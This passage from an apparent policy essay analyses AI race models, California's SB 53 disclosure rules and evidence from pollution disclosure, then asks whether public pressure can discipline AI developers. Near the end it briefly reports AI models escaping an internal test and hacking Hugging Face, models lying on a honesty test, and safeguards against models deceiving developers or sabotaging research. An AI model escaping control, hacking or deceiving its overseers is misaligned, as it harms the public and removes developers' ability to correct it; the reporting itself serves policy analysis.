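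Developers can still have an incentive to rush even when a disaster would hurt them too. Suppose two developers can each rush or wait for better safeguards, and the first to build wins $100 billion. Whoever builds, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that hurts both equally. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

| What one developer can expect on average | If the disaster costs each developer $800 billion | If it costs each developer $1.5 trillion |
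|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It rushes and its rival waits | Gains $20 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| Both rush | Loses $30 billion | Loses $100 billion |
| It waits and its rival rushes | Loses $80 billion | Loses $150 billion |

With the $800 billion disaster, each developer does better by rushing, whether or not its rival rushes. Both therefore rush and expect to lose money, even though they know all the figures. With the larger disaster, rushing is worse than waiting if the rival waits, so a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Greater exposure to losses therefore helps only if the developers trust each other to wait.

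In both columns, winning is worth $100 billion more than losing, however bad the disaster is. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a more elaborate race model on this fact. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect their decisions about whether to race, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains. Tan calls the conditions in which they race despite expecting to lose the "suicide region", and concludes that voluntary coordination won't free them from it. In this model, even incidents that proved the danger was real would not stop the race.

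Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

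Barnett accepts that competition can push companies to take more risk, but doubts that it makes AI progress much faster than society should want. He argues that companies would lobby for an industry-wide slowdown if they wanted one, and he knew of no such lobbying. OpenAI's 2026 request for stronger rules in California is some evidence against him, though it asked for much less than an industry-wide slowdown.

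### How disclosure can build trust

Askell and colleagues say companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more when all are careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating on careful rivals, and lose more when everyone cheats. Cooperation here means taking adequate precautions, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

Information about safety practices can provide some of that trust. In the example with the $1.5 trillion disaster, a developer that is only 40% sure its rival will wait should rush. If the rival's published commitments raise that to 60%, it should wait. With the $800 billion disaster, the developer should rush even if it is certain that the rival will wait, so better information about the rival would not change its decision.

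SB 53 makes such commitments somewhat easier to believe, because large developers must follow their published frameworks and announce material changes. If a developer openly weakens a safeguard, a rival that has held back will learn of it within about a month. The rival may then weaken its own safeguards, since distrust can reinforce itself as easily as trust can. A secret breach is harder for rivals to detect, and the law's penalties are tiny compared with a $100 billion prize.

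OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how the nuclear industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues compare it with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry that experts generally consider less successful. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

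### What happens when rivals know how strong they are

Information about capabilities can have the opposite effect. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that lowers its safety level from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 0.3 to its score, but raises the chance of disaster if it wins from 10% to 40%.

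In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team suffers fully from a disaster, so the model already includes the exposure that Barnett emphasises, but teams still cut corners because they also dislike losing to each other.

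The model compares three levels of information:

- **No information.** Teams don't know even their own capability. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
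- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

In a simple example of the public case, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just below 0.3. The second team would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which it would accept because losing would be worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.2, where the rival could catch up only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If its lead had been 0.9, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.9, with a 10% chance of disaster.

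Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. Public information is riskier than private information in the first two rows but safer in the third, where rivalry is milder and capability matters less relative to corner-cutting. With private information, disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas with public information two strong teams of similar capability are enough to make it likely.

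The no-information case is no longer a realistic choice. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers test their own models constantly and can buy access to their rivals' products. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm comes from teams knowing who is ahead and by how much. Every team already knows exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster, so the result doesn't show that it is harmful to learn how dangerous AI is.

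### Why a less certain race changes the result

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is minute. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a race between two countries. If the countries' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger country wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. The older model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

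Public information makes countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. When a small lead is decisive and the countries are bitter rivals, the second effect can outweigh the first, making public information more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, public information is safer. In one set of simulations with high enmity, the switch comes at an *m* of about 6. The two papers agree that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

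Cold War examples suggest that information about a rival can either prevent a race or speed it up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented that race. But when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was slightly ahead, the United States sped up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases are a weak test of it.

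It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. The paper suggests that decisiveness is high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers expect rapid, predictable progress. That describes AI in 2026 better than it did in 2023, when the paper warned against hype about imminent human-level AI. But commercial competition has no obvious end, and a company a few months behind can still sell its models. Executives who expect the first superhuman AI to decide the race will probably behave as if *m* were high, even if they are wrong.

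In another version of the model, both countries test the technology during the race, so the loser can also cause a disaster. The risk is higher because each country's caution protects it less. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several companies release powerful models and a cautious company is still exposed to the others' mistakes.

### Which disclosures help, and which may speed up the race

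Disclosure laws can reduce the danger by treating information about safety and capabilities differently.

| Information | Likely effect on rivals | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators | Builds trust and makes open backsliding visible | Large developers publish it |
| Dangers that other companies' models may share | Corrects mistaken estimates | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments, but incident reports are confidential |
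| Capabilities of models in use only inside the company | May start a sprint if the race is close | Large developers send summaries of risk assessments to the state in confidence |
| Training methods | Help weaker rivals catch up | The law does not require publication |

The law's division is mostly sensible. Rivals can test a released model themselves, so a transparency report reveals little about its capabilities that they couldn't find out anyway. But news of a model still inside the company could reveal that a rival is about to lose its lead. Sending that information to a government office allows some scrutiny without alerting competitors.

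Some documents reveal both a danger and how capable a model is. If a developer states that its model can now give expert help with chemical weapons, rivals learn that they should check their own models, but they also learn how good the developer's model is at chemistry. A developer could publish the danger, the test and the safeguard, and give detailed scores only to the government or an outside evaluator. Redaction for public safety already leaves some room for this.

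Confidential incident reports can also keep safety information from developers who need it. If a model deceives its developer's engineers in a new way, other developers may need to know within days, but SB 53 has no provision for passing the report on to them. A scheme like the nuclear industry's could share the technical cause of a failure without revealing how far ahead the company is.

Disclosing training methods carries the clearest danger. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability to be central to AI governance, describes a developer that releases information about its model and training data. Slower companies use it to approach the frontier, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil argues in *The limits of liability* (2024) that courts could not sensibly hold the developer that released the information responsible for the resulting harm.

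Sharing technology can also give rivals a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races between great powers, describes a pact in which the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A public disclosure law can't create this incentive, because rivals get the information whether or not they hold back.

### Safety research that nobody wants to pay for

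Weil disagrees with Barnett about the main market failure. In Weil's view, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of better AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Liability could make developers take that risk into account, but they would still have too little reason to do safety research, because research findings are a public good. Many companies can use the same finding, and it is hard to keep any of them from doing so.

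Suppose courts made every developer pay in full for the harm it caused, and a $300 million research project would save each of ten developers $100 million in damages. The project is worth $1 billion to the ten together, but none of them would pay for it alone. If one did, the other nine could use the results for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund it.

Developers have some reason to give safety research away. A rival's accident could kill their staff or turn the public against the whole industry, so each developer benefits when the others use better safeguards. That benefit makes a developer willing to share a technique it already has, but it doesn't fund research into new ones. Weil suggests supporting that research with prizes and other public subsidies, with private philanthropy continuing to help.

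Requiring companies to publish every safety technique would spread existing techniques faster, but it could discourage a company from developing new ones if it hoped to profit from being safer than its rivals. SB 53 does not require this, and it exempts trade secrets, so a rival may learn that a safeguard exists without learning how to build it.

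## What happened when polluters had to disclose

Outsiders who buy nothing from a company can still make its harmful conduct expensive by protesting at its sites, complaining to the local newspaper or pressing officials to hold up its permits. This added cost is an implicit tax. Much of the evidence on it comes from pollution, because American governments have made polluters publish information since the 1980s, largely for the benefit of people who live nearby.

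Suppose a newspaper reports the damage done by the steelworks that could fit a filter for $10 per tonne, and the resulting campaign costs the works $12 per tonne in delayed permits, legal fees and staff who leave. The works will fit the filter if doing so would end the campaign, but would carry on polluting if the campaign cost only $8 per tonne. A Pigouvian tax would charge for the full damage of $30 per tonne. The campaign's implicit tax can work at a much lower level, as long as it exceeds the cost of the remedy, but it isn't set according to the harm. Its size depends on how many people hear about the pollution, how much it frightens them and how well they organise.

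Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, doubt that neighbours will often manage to campaign against a polluter. Such a campaign faces much the same obstacles as Coase's bargaining, including the temptation to leave the effort to others.

### Fracking before and after disclosure

Fracking extracts oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure. The wells bring up large amounts of very salty wastewater, and some of it reaches rivers through spills, leaks and dumping. Since 2005, federal law has exempted most fracking from the drinking-water rules on underground injection. Between 2010 and 2015, many states made operators disclose where each newly fracked well was, who ran it and which chemicals went into it. Operators usually file this information on FracFocus, a public website. The forms do not include how much pollution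 a well has caused.

*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) tested whether these rules made rivers cleaner. The study combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water readings taken between 2006 and 2019. The readings came from 2,209 watersheds, which are areas whose streams drain to a common outlet and which averaged about 230 square miles. The study tracked four substances that are abundant in fracking wastewater: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. Public monitoring stations had measured all four for years, so the study did not rely on operators' own reports and included readings from before the rules began.

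The states adopted their rules at different times. For each state, the study compared watersheds that had fracking with nearby watersheds that had none, before and after the state's rule took effect. If, for example, salt levels fell by 12% in the fracked watersheds and by 2% in their neighbours, the rule's estimated effect would be a fall of about 10%, because weather, farming or road salt should have affected both groups. A change in technology or federal policy is also unlikely to explain improvements that followed 16 different starting dates.

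Concentrations of the four substances fell by 14% on average when the comparison watersheds came from anywhere in the same state, and by 9% when they came from the same river sub-basin. The smaller figure may be too low because some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream of fracking and became cleaner too. When the researchers used only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the estimated fall was close to 17%. The result for bromide alone was not statistically significant.

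These percentages refer to the total amount of each substance in the water, including what was there naturally. A second test came closer to measuring the effect of an individual well. Salt levels normally spike 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. After the disclosure rules, those spikes were 22% smaller.

The study also checked for explanations other than disclosure. Fracked and unfracked watersheds had followed similar trends before the rules. Phosphorus and other signs of general water quality, which fracking does not directly affect, showed no consistent change. Salt levels also did not fall significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Some states had also tightened their rules on wastewater or drilling standards, but allowing for this made little difference to the estimates.

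Bonetti and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the improvement to cleaner operation and the rest to a small drop in the number of new wells. Output per well did not fall. In the four states with suitable records, the frequency of spills and other incidents fell by 5 to 6%. Operators could make these changes without giving up drilling, which would have cost them much more. The study cites estimates of $800,000 per well for better well integrity and $1.6 million for proper wastewater treatment, while a well costs $4 million to $12 million in total.

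### Who put pressure on the operators

After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking and the environment, local anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. None of these increases began before the rules, which makes it less likely that rising anger caused both the rules and the cleaner water. Salt levels fell more in counties that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in counties where press coverage, volunteering and protests grew the most.

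Easier access to the information also seems to have helped. FracFocus improved its website three times during the study, and each improvement coincided with a further fall in salt levels. In 2015, for example, it published its chemical data as a searchable database, after long criticism from the environmental group SkyTruth. Water quality also improved more in states that gave operators less time to file.

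Pollution might have fallen because companies learned better methods from each other's forms, rather than because of public pressure. The researchers think this is unlikely because the forms list the chemicals that go into a well, while the salt comes out of the rock. Operators did report using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals once they had to disclose them. But water quality improved about as much where the chemical mix had barely changed as where it had become much less toxic. Public pressure seems to have changed how operators handled wastewater, which strongly affected the salt in rivers, as well as their use of chemicals that alarmed people but added little salt.

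The evidence that the rules made water cleaner is strong, but the evidence on the role of public pressure is weaker because counties with a newspaper and an active environmental group differ from other counties in many ways. For instance, pressure rose more in wealthier and better-educated counties, which may also have had more attentive local officials. The study also doesn't estimate the implicit tax in dollars, so we can't tell whether operators came to bear all of the harm or only a fraction of it.

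Some of the pressure also depended on government. Operators could expect public anger to lead to inspections, lawsuits or a ban, and New York was debating a ban at the time. A protest puts more pressure on a company when officials can act on it.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, a much older and larger programme, has a less certain record. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak and the earlier discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York showed that residents often did not know what nearby plants were using. Congress responded in 1986 with a right-to-know law, which included the inventory. Manufacturing plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports. The first set, in 1989, showed 22,000 facilities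 producing about 6 billion pounds of reportable substances, according to Beierle, in *Environmental Information Disclosure*.

*The Philadelphia Inquirer* named major polluters in Pennsylvania the day after the first data were published, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed the names and addresses of leading polluters, along with the health effects of their chemicals. Reported chemical releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. The EPA described the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools, and about 35 states passed expanded versions of it.

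The fall is not comparable to the 9 to 14% in the fracking study, though it is much larger. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend, and every large manufacturer in the country had to report at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Releases might have fallen without disclosure. The figures also came from the plants themselves, and the government checked only about 50 plants in its quality surveys. Some companies reported total releases smaller than the sum of their own figures for air, water and land.

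Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for the cause of the fall in one industry, oil refining. The reported improvement seems to have been real. Refineries' toxic air releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, even though they were producing more fuel, including more of the kinds associated with toxic releases, and using more of the main toxic inputs. Their toxic water releases rose by about 54%, although the amounts were much smaller.

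Bui credits much of the improvement to older regulation of other pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, rather than to disclosure. Equipment that removes those pollutants can also remove toxic chemicals. Counties that fail national air-quality standards face stricter rules, which often require particular equipment. Refineries in those counties released 2.6 fewer pounds of toxic chemicals per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries. The average was 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also released less toxic pollution into the air.

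Differences between state policies provide a more direct test of disclosure. Some states relied on the federal inventory alone, some added reporting requirements, technical advice or grants, and others set numerical goals for cutting toxic releases statewide. After adjusting for how dirty each refinery was at the start, Bui found that extra reporting and advice made no significant difference. Refineries in states with numerical goals released 7.7 fewer pounds per barrel of daily capacity, a very large effect given that the average was under 9.

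Bui concludes that disclosure most likely reduced pollution by prompting state and local governments to set stricter policies. Refineries in the states with goals were much dirtier to begin with, so they may have had more easy cuts to make than the adjustment allows for. But the same pattern appears when Bui compares refineries in those states before and after the goals came in. This evidence suggests that publishing the figures helped residents mainly because governments used them.

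Some critics also thought the programme cost too much. Logomasini's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2010), a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites an estimate of up to $3.4 billion for all of the EPA's right-to-know rules. If air-quality rules and state goals caused much of the fall in releases, the spending achieved less than the headline figures suggest.

### Did investors and home buyers react?

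Early studies suggested that the inventory worked through the stock market. *Information Regulation* (Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari, 2003) summarises three of them. Hamilton found in 1995 that the share prices of reporting companies dropped when the first data came out. Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest drops later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Khanna and colleagues found that in later years investors punished companies whose record had worsened relative to their competitors'. If these results are right, disclosure cost polluting companies' shareholders money within a day.

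Bui found a flaw in the method. The studies predicted each company's share price from the movement of the whole market, then treated any gap between the actual and predicted price on announcement day as a reaction to the data. They also counted each company as a separate piece of evidence. But the EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day could move many of the shares together, making their movements closer to one observation than to many. The 1990 data, for example, came out on the day the oil cartel OPEC announced a price increase, and oil companies' shares did better than predicted.

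With the older method, Bui also found that shares of reporting oil companies fell about 0.7% on the first announcement day. The effect disappeared once she treated the companies as a single portfolio. Only four of the 50 days around the announcements showed a statistically significant movement, two up and two down, and chance would produce two or three. Shares of oil companies with nothing to report performed about the same. Her correction covers only the oil industry, so investors may have reacted in other industries, but the earlier studies of all industries have the flaw she corrected.

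House prices offer another test, since buyers who learn that a plant is releasing dangerous chemicals should pay less to live near it. Bui and Mayer studied price changes in 247 Massachusetts postal areas and found no significant effect, either when the first data came out or when releases later fell. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a price rise of more than 0.5% from a large fall in toxic releases. Prices reacted no more strongly in areas with many newspaper readers. Releases also fell no faster in communities that seemed better able to organise against a polluter, which suggests that local campaigns did not cause the decline.

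Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari reached a different result in Philadelphia, using 40,863 individual home sales from the year before and the year after the first data release. Prices fell after the release, but only for homes at a moderate distance from a source of emissions. Prices did not change for homes more than a mile away or for homes very close to a plant, perhaps because buyers of the closest homes already knew about the plant. An average for a whole postal area could easily hide an effect this local, so both studies may be right.

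Even a large fall in house prices would have been an odd way to discipline a polluter, because the loss falls on homeowners, who are among the victims. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer may not care about nearby property values, and might even gain from a fall if it wants cheap land for expansion. Homeowners also cannot escape as cheaply as a shopper who learns that a food is unhealthy, because buyers now know that the house is next to a polluter.

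### Pounds of chemicals and risks to health

The inventory reports releases in pounds, but a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of acetone. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds of acetone and 100 pounds of arsenic a year. If it halves the acetone, its total falls by almost 50% and it may drop off the newspaper's list of the worst polluters, while its neighbours breathe as much arsenic as before.

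Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared two ways that state governments used federal data on pollution from industrial plants. Some passed the raw figures for plants in their state on to the public, which lowered the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risks. Others processed the figures into reports and analysis that people could interpret, and health risks fell significantly. The researchers conclude that passing on the raw data alone was ineffective, and in some cases counterproductive.

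*How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) studied how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added many more chemicals to the list. Relative to smaller firms, large firms showed a similar pattern, reducing their overall emissions but not significantly reducing the most harmful ones. Plants near their company's headquarters improved more than distant ones and made deeper cuts in the most harmful emissions. This may be because the managers who could order a clean-up cared more about their standing in the town where they lived.

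Findings conflict on whether private or publicly listed companies respond more to disclosure. Doshi and colleagues found that plants owned by private firms improved more than those owned by listed ones. In the fracking study, water quality improved more where listed companies owned a larger share of the wells. Bocconi University's *Pressuring Extraction Companies to Be More Transparent* also describes private fracking companies as less responsive to public pressure, and calls for stronger incentives or direct regulation for them.

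### When disclosure reduced harm to outsiders

In the successful cases, the harm was continuous and somebody could measure it. Fracking operators disclosed only what they were doing, but public stations and volunteer groups could test the rivers for salt, and any improvement showed up within a year or two. With the Toxics Release Inventory, residents mostly had to trust the polluter's own figures. Where the published number was a poor guide to the danger, companies improved the number without necessarily reducing the danger.

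The victims mostly lived near the source, so they could recognise the stream or the plant in a news story, and could meet and protest without travelling far. Disclosure may not always need nearby victims to work. Greenhouse gases harm people all over the world, yet studies of mandatory greenhouse-gas reporting in Britain and the United States, which Bonetti and colleagues review in an earlier version of their paper, found cuts in emissions of 7 to 15%. But one of these studies attributes the American cuts mainly to companies learning from comparisons with each other, rather than to public pressure. Leuz, in *Can Transparency and Public Pressure Help Mitigate Environmental Externalities*, welcomes such reporting but warns that disclosure alone cannot deal with climate change.

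Few residents read the raw forms. Newspapers reported on them, campaign groups used them to organize protests, and state officials used them to write health reports. The fracking rules had larger effects where these intermediaries already existed, so the same law can have much less effect in a place that has lost its local paper.

Companies also had to keep reporting. Plants published new figures every year, and operators filed a form for each newly fracked well, so neighbours could see whether a company had improved and renew the pressure if it hadn't. A company that expects to be in the news again next year has a reason to clean up now, which it would not have if it had to report only once.

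Finally, companies had an affordable remedy. Fracking operators could handle wastewater more carefully without producing less oil and gas. Bui estimates that a refinery lost only about 1% in productivity when its toxic releases fell sharply. These studies give little reason to think that an implicit tax would make companies abandon a profitable activity. The number of new fracking wells fell only slightly, despite protests and the threat of bans.

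Governments were involved in most of these successes, by setting goals, processing data or posing a threat of stricter rules. It is therefore hard to say how much public pressure would achieve on its own. AI developers may not face similar conditions, and even if they did, the size of the effects would matter.

### If the harm were a single disaster

A 9 to 14% cut in river salt is a modest but certain benefit, because the water is that much cleaner all year round. A single irreversible disaster either happens or doesn't, so the closest equivalent is a 9 to 14% cut in its probability. In the safeguard example, this would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to between 2.6% and 2.7%.

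The percentages from water pollution may not carry over to the risk of a disaster, but they give a sense of scale. Spills may be a better guide than salt levels because they are also accidents. Their frequency fell by only 5 to 6%.

| | Yearly chance of an accident | Chance of at least one in 20 years | Outsiders' expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 46% | $3 billion |
| A cut as large as the fall in fracking spills | 2.8–2.9% | 44% | $2.8–2.9 billion |
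| A cut as large as the fall in river salt | 2.6–2.7% | 41–43% | $2.6–2.7 billion |
| The safeguard | 1% | 18% | $1 billion |

If disclosure cut the danger by as much as river salt fell, the cut would be worth $270 million to $420 million a year to outsiders, compared with $2 billion for the safeguard. That could easily justify a disclosure law, but most of the danger would remain.

Partial pressure may also achieve nothing. A fracking company under mild pressure can be a little more careful at each well, which makes the river a little cleaner. But the developer in the example has one expensive safeguard that it either buys or doesn't. Without other reasons to act, it will buy the safeguard only if protest and bad publicity cost it at least the $150 million a year that customers won't cover. If they cost it $140 million, it would put up with them and outsiders would be no safer.

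It would also be very hard to tell whether disclosure was working. The fracking researchers had hundreds of thousands of water readings, but here the only evidence might be a decade without an accident. Nobody could detect from that whether the yearly risk had fallen from 3% to 2.6%, which would lengthen the average wait for an accident from 33 years to 38. Campaigners would have no improvement to point to, and a developer that had done nothing could cite the same clean record as one that had spent $200 million.

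The law that created the Toxics Release Inventory also required communities to prepare emergency procedures for accidental releases. Firefighters, hospitals and police had to know where plants stored toxic chemicals and how to handle them. The law therefore did not rely on public pressure alone to deal with sudden disasters. Studies of the inventory measure routine pollution, so they don't show whether publishing it made another Bhopal less likely.

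## Whether public pressure can reach AI developers

If publicity influenced AI developers as it seems to have influenced fracking companies, no regulator would need to decide how safe a model must be. Developers would publish their safety plans and test results, experts and journalists would read them, and a company that looked careless would lose customers, staff and goodwill. Safety expectations could also change as fast as the technology, because no legislature would have to approve them.

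It is hard to find a named person who defends this whole chain of reasoning, but Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, comes close. He thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. Gallagher, who reports Ball's view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, agrees about policymakers but doesn't trust the companies to write the standards either.

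Ball addresses who should write the rules, but not what happens to a company that writes weak ones. Anthropic's answer is to try to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

### What $150 million of pressure would look like

To close the gap that customers leave in the safeguard example, publicity must make going without the safeguard at least $150 million a year more expensive than having it. That is a small sum for a leading developer. Anthropic's annual revenue was nearing $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher, so $150 million would be less than 1% of it.

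If the developer earns $100 a year from each of its 10 million customers, bad publicity would have to drive away 1.5 million of them to close the $150 million gap. Public pressure may work more easily through staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and if a reputation for carelessness forced it to pay each of them $30,000 more a year, the extra wages would be enough to close the gap.

However, the $150 million has to be the difference between what bad publicity costs the developer without the safeguard and what it costs with it. Suppose those costs are $500 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it, because many critics can't tell the difference or object to the whole business. Installing the safeguard then saves only $100 million, so the developer leaves it out and puts up with the protests. Even enormous public anger won't affect the decision if it falls equally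 on careful and careless companies.

If outsiders have only a one in ten chance each year of discovering that the safeguard is missing, the discovery must cost the developer $1.5 billion to have the same effect.

### What readers learn from a safety report

People who lived near fracking wells could test the water in nearby rivers themselves. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but they depend on the developer for information about most of what happens before then.

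In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex with a safety report of the kind SB 53 requires. In the report, OpenAI disclosed that this was the first model it had launched with a "High" rating for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its danger levels and safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. This disclosure is candid, and a bank's security team could use it. But the rating doesn't give a probability, so nobody can tell from it whether the yearly chance of a disaster is nearer 3% or 1%, or how much a particular safeguard lowers it.

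Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, campaigns for companies to keep commitments like these, so it is not a neutral judge. But if the description is right, any detailed commitment that campaigners catch Anthropic breaking is probably a voluntary one.

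The more revealing publications are voluntary. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing Risk Reports, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews a list of lapses from the August 2026 edition. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Fracking operators never had to publish anything like this about their mistakes. Readers still can't judge how close the unmonitored agents came to doing harm, and a rival that admits to nothing may look safer than Anthropic.

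Some of the worst dangers may also arise before outsiders have anything to test. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal test, and one of them was unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but the public doesn't see them.

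### Catching companies that break their own rules

Outsiders who can't measure the danger can at least check whether a company keeps its promises. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its promises with GPT-5.3-Codex, in what may have been the first public complaint under SB 53. It argued that the model's "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI released it without them.

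OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also had no definitive way to measure that independence, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own staff. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

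OpenAI published its framework and safety reports before SB 53 existed. Under the law, a broken promise could also be a violation, which made the complaint more newsworthy, but the company still wrote the promise and was the first to interpret it.

Gallagher describes two other disputes. In February 2026 Google released an update to a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a difficult test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, then said that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

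In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%. The exact threshold made the first breach easy to spot, but it also gave the company a score to aim just below, much as a chemical plant could reduce the total pounds of chemicals it released without releasing any less arsenic.

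Gallagher does not report that any of these companies withdrew a model.

A company can also change its own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

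Karnofsky's account counts against the publicity argument. The more a company would be hurt by admitting that it has crossed a line, the more reason it has to decide that it hasn't, and outsiders usually can't check. The rules also change while people are trying to enforce them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw the February change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. People who believe this will not reward the next company that makes a safety commitment.

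### The clearest change in conduct

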